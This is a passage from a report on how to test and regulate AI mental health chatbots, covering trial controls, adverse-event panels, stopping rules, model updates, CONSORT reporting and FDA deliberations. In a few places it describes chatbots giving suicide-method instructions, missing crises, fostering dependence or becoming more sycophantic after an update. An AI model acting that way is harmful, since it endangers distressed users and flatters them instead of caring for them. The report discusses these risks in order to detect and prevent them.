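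After release, a company can count events in a much larger group than a trial's, but it usually has no control group. One useful endpoint is the share of confirmed crises that the product missed. The company can estimate this partly from random samples of unflagged conversations, as in the revised Ash audit. It could also invite a random sample of new users to answer follow-up surveys, and keep contacting them even if they delete the app.

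### How the control group changes the choice

A trial with a waitlist control can compare serious events and deterioration, but a difference in dropout would be weak evidence about the chatbot because people on a waitlist tend to stay. Discontinuation can be compared more fairly if the control group uses a workbook, though neither control produces conversations for reviewers to read.

A sham chatbot, which chats but does not deliver the therapy, would solve that problem. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), trials of digital mental health devices typically use a sham or active control that matches the device in everything except its therapeutic element. This helps keep participants from knowing which version they have. Both groups would produce transcripts, and the same reviewers could search them for crises. However, if talking to any chatbot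 every night makes people dependent, it will do so in both groups, and the trial will show no difference. Researchers who want to measure dependence therefore need a control group without a chatbot.

### Who judges the events

Regular contact with participants is a good way to find adverse events, but someone other than the person making contact should decide what caused them. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events* praises the monitoring in EMPOWER, a trial of an app for preventing relapse in schizophrenia. Every fortnight, a peer support worker phoned participants, knowing which treatment each one was receiving. The trial recorded 13 adverse events related to the app, one of them serious.

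The review recommends an independent committee that includes people who understand the technology, and a blinded panel for serious or predefined events. Blinding is hard because transcripts reveal which group a participant was in. To avoid this, a coordinator can write the panel a neutral summary of each case, with dates, symptoms and medical care but no mention of the product. Two clinicians then judge separately whether the case meets the registered definition, and a third settles disagreements. The panel should also see a random sample of the cases that staff dismissed, to check for events that were wrongly excluded.

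The panel needs the transcript to judge whether the product caused an event, so that step has to come second and cannot be blind. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events* suggests asking when the problem began, whether the participant had ever had it before, and what the participant thinks caused it. The review also suggests that researchers write down how their product might do harm before the trial begins. For example, a team might write that late-night conversations could reduce users' sleep and so worsen their mood. If users then report poor sleep, the panel has a plausible explanation that was written before the reports came in.

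### When to stop a trial

A stopping rule sets out in advance what results would make researchers pause or end a trial. A committee independent of the research team normally applies it, because the researchers should not see results by group while the trial is running. Such rules rarely end trials of psychological treatments. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events* cites a 2014 review that found only one mental health trial that had been stopped because of unacceptable adverse events.

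Suppose a committee will pause a trial if three or more of the first 100 chatbot users have a serious event from any cause. If 1% of similar people would have had one anyway and the chatbot adds no risk, there is an 8% chance of a pause. That chance rises to 88% if the chatbot raises the rate to 5%, but only to 32% if it doubles the rate to 2%. The rule therefore gives participants little protection against a moderate increase in risk.

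Committees that test repeatedly for a difference also face more false alarms. With five equally spaced looks at the data, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Researchers usually require strong evidence to stop a trial early because the treatment works. They can reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm, since a mistaken pause delays the trial while a mistaken decision to continue can injure people.

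Some events should trigger a pause after a single case, whatever the statistics show. If a chatbot gives a suicidal participant instructions for a suicide method, the team already knows that the product can do this, and can keep new participants from using it until the fault is fixed.

### When the model changes during a trial

Unlike a drug, an AI counsellor may change during a trial. Six of the 17 chatbots in the refusal test by Nepal and colleagues came out during the study period, and the researchers argue that each release needs its own test.

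The simplest approach is to keep the same version of the system for the whole trial. But the supplier may withdraw the underlying model, and leaving a known fault in place would be unethical. If the model has to change, the team should record the date, run the same test conversations before and after, and report results for each version. They should compare users of the new version only with control participants who joined in the same period, because recruitment and the season may also have changed.

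An update can also weaken the safety evidence from a trial with no serious events. If 300 people use a chatbot and none has a serious event, the upper 95% bound on the risk is 1%. But if only the last 60 used the version the company releases, the bound for that version is 4.9%. Using all 300 assumes that the update did not affect safety, which the team would need to justify.

FDA can authorise planned changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes and how it will test them. According to the executive summary, for generative devices FDA would consider how specific the plan is, what limits it sets on automatic updates, and how the company would track performance and inform users. The law firm Venable (2025) notes that it is still unresolved how specific a plan must be. A plan to "improve empathy" could cover almost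 any change, including one that makes a chatbot more sycophantic.

### Reporting guidelines

CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, long had only one item on harms. An extension on harms was added in 2004, but researchers did not apply it consistently. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela, Golder and colleagues, 2023) replaces that extension, modifies 13 items and adds three. It covers how researchers define, collect and analyse harms, and how they report people who withdraw because of them.

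Under CONSORT 2025, the updated version of the main guideline, researchers should state how they defined and assessed harms, report all harms in each group, explain any rules for stopping early, and disclose important changes made after the trial began. They should also describe how the treatment was actually delivered, including fidelity.

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of CONSORT for trials of AI products, requires researchers to name the version of the algorithm they tested. They must also report any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors, or justify not doing one. For an AI counsellor, such errors would include missed crises and dangerous advice, even when no one came to harm.

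CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies that assess the health advice of generative chatbots. The audit by Nepal and colleagues, for example, followed CHART. It helps readers learn which model and prompts produced the answers. A trial with patients still needs CONSORT, because even a complete account of a chatbot's answers leaves out what happened to the people who read them.

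These are guidelines for reporting, so a poorly designed trial can comply with all of them. If researchers asked about harm only once, after a third of participants had left, a good report will show that weakness but cannot correct it.

### What American regulators have asked for

The FDA's advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. They wanted trials to go beyond the PHQ-9 and measure daily functioning, patient-reported outcomes, and how often the device misses a real danger (its false-negative rate for safety events). They also wanted few exclusions, stronger controls than a waitlist, and stepwise testing that begins with clinicians supervising the device. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

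False-negative rates are the hardest item on this list to measure, because researchers cannot calculate them from the device's own alerts. Admitting more high-risk people would make the estimate more useful but would also require closer supervision.

The advisers considered the device much riskier if people could buy it without a prescription, and riskier still if it also diagnosed them. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials involving specialists. All this was advice, and the executive summary states that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

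In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. Its proposed framework would set requirements according to a device's clinical significance and autonomy (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*). Manufacturers would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance clinically, an approach loosely modelled on the training of doctors. This paper is not guidance either, and in it FDA seeks comment on 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). By early November the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

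No generative AI product for a mental health condition had FDA authorisation by late September 2026. Moen (2026) found none on the agency's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices (*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on an app company's website). In July, the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription digital treatment for symptoms of schizophrenia such as loss of motivation, but it is not conversational AI.

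### How much evidence before release?

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants large trials before companies can sell these devices. Abrams's *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, given on the group's behalf, calls for well-powered randomised trials with strong comparison groups, data on how the software's responses drift over time, and the highest risk class as the default. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026), from the same group, calls for at least two randomised trials, perhaps against licensed therapists or drug treatment.

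Their case rests partly on what happened after other devices reached the market. Abrams cites pulse oximeters, which often misread blood oxygen in people with dark skin. The pandemic exposed this fault, but years later FDA's performance standard still did not fully address it. According to the minutes, Abrams also warned that companies could use an authorisation to defend themselves against harmed customers. Diana Zuckerman, another critic at the meeting, doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor devices that change frequently.

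Developers answer that delay also harms people, because those in distress are already using general-purpose chatbots. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the committee that people turn to generative AI because their needs are unmet, and that existing rules address the main risks of wellness products such as Ash. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, proposed that developers test their own models continually while FDA audits the process. He also cautioned against demanding perfection and compared the devices to self-driving cars, which are judged against human performance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access and discourage investment.

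Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards.

Trials of a few hundred people can reveal common harms. No ordinary trial can measure very rare ones, but that isn't a reason to avoid trials of this size, or trials of a few thousand when a product is meant for people with severe depression. The argument about delay also depends on the assumption that a purpose-built counsellor is safer than the chatbot people would otherwise use. Researchers can test this by using a general-purpose chatbot as the control, as Kuta and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

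Monitoring after release can compensate for a smaller trial only if someone is obliged to do it properly. Manufacturers of authorised devices must report certain adverse events to the FDA, but reports from patients and clinicians are voluntary, and most mental health apps are sold as wellness products that the agency does not review. A company that wants to release a product on less evidence should therefore accept a compulsory follow-up study, with registered endpoints and a stopping rule.

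A company with many new users could randomise such a study by assigning half of them at random to start immediately and half to start six weeks later, then following both groups through surveys and health records. With about 47,000 people in total, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000, if the company kept track of nearly everyone. People at immediate risk in either group would need human help straight away, and the company would have to include them in the count.
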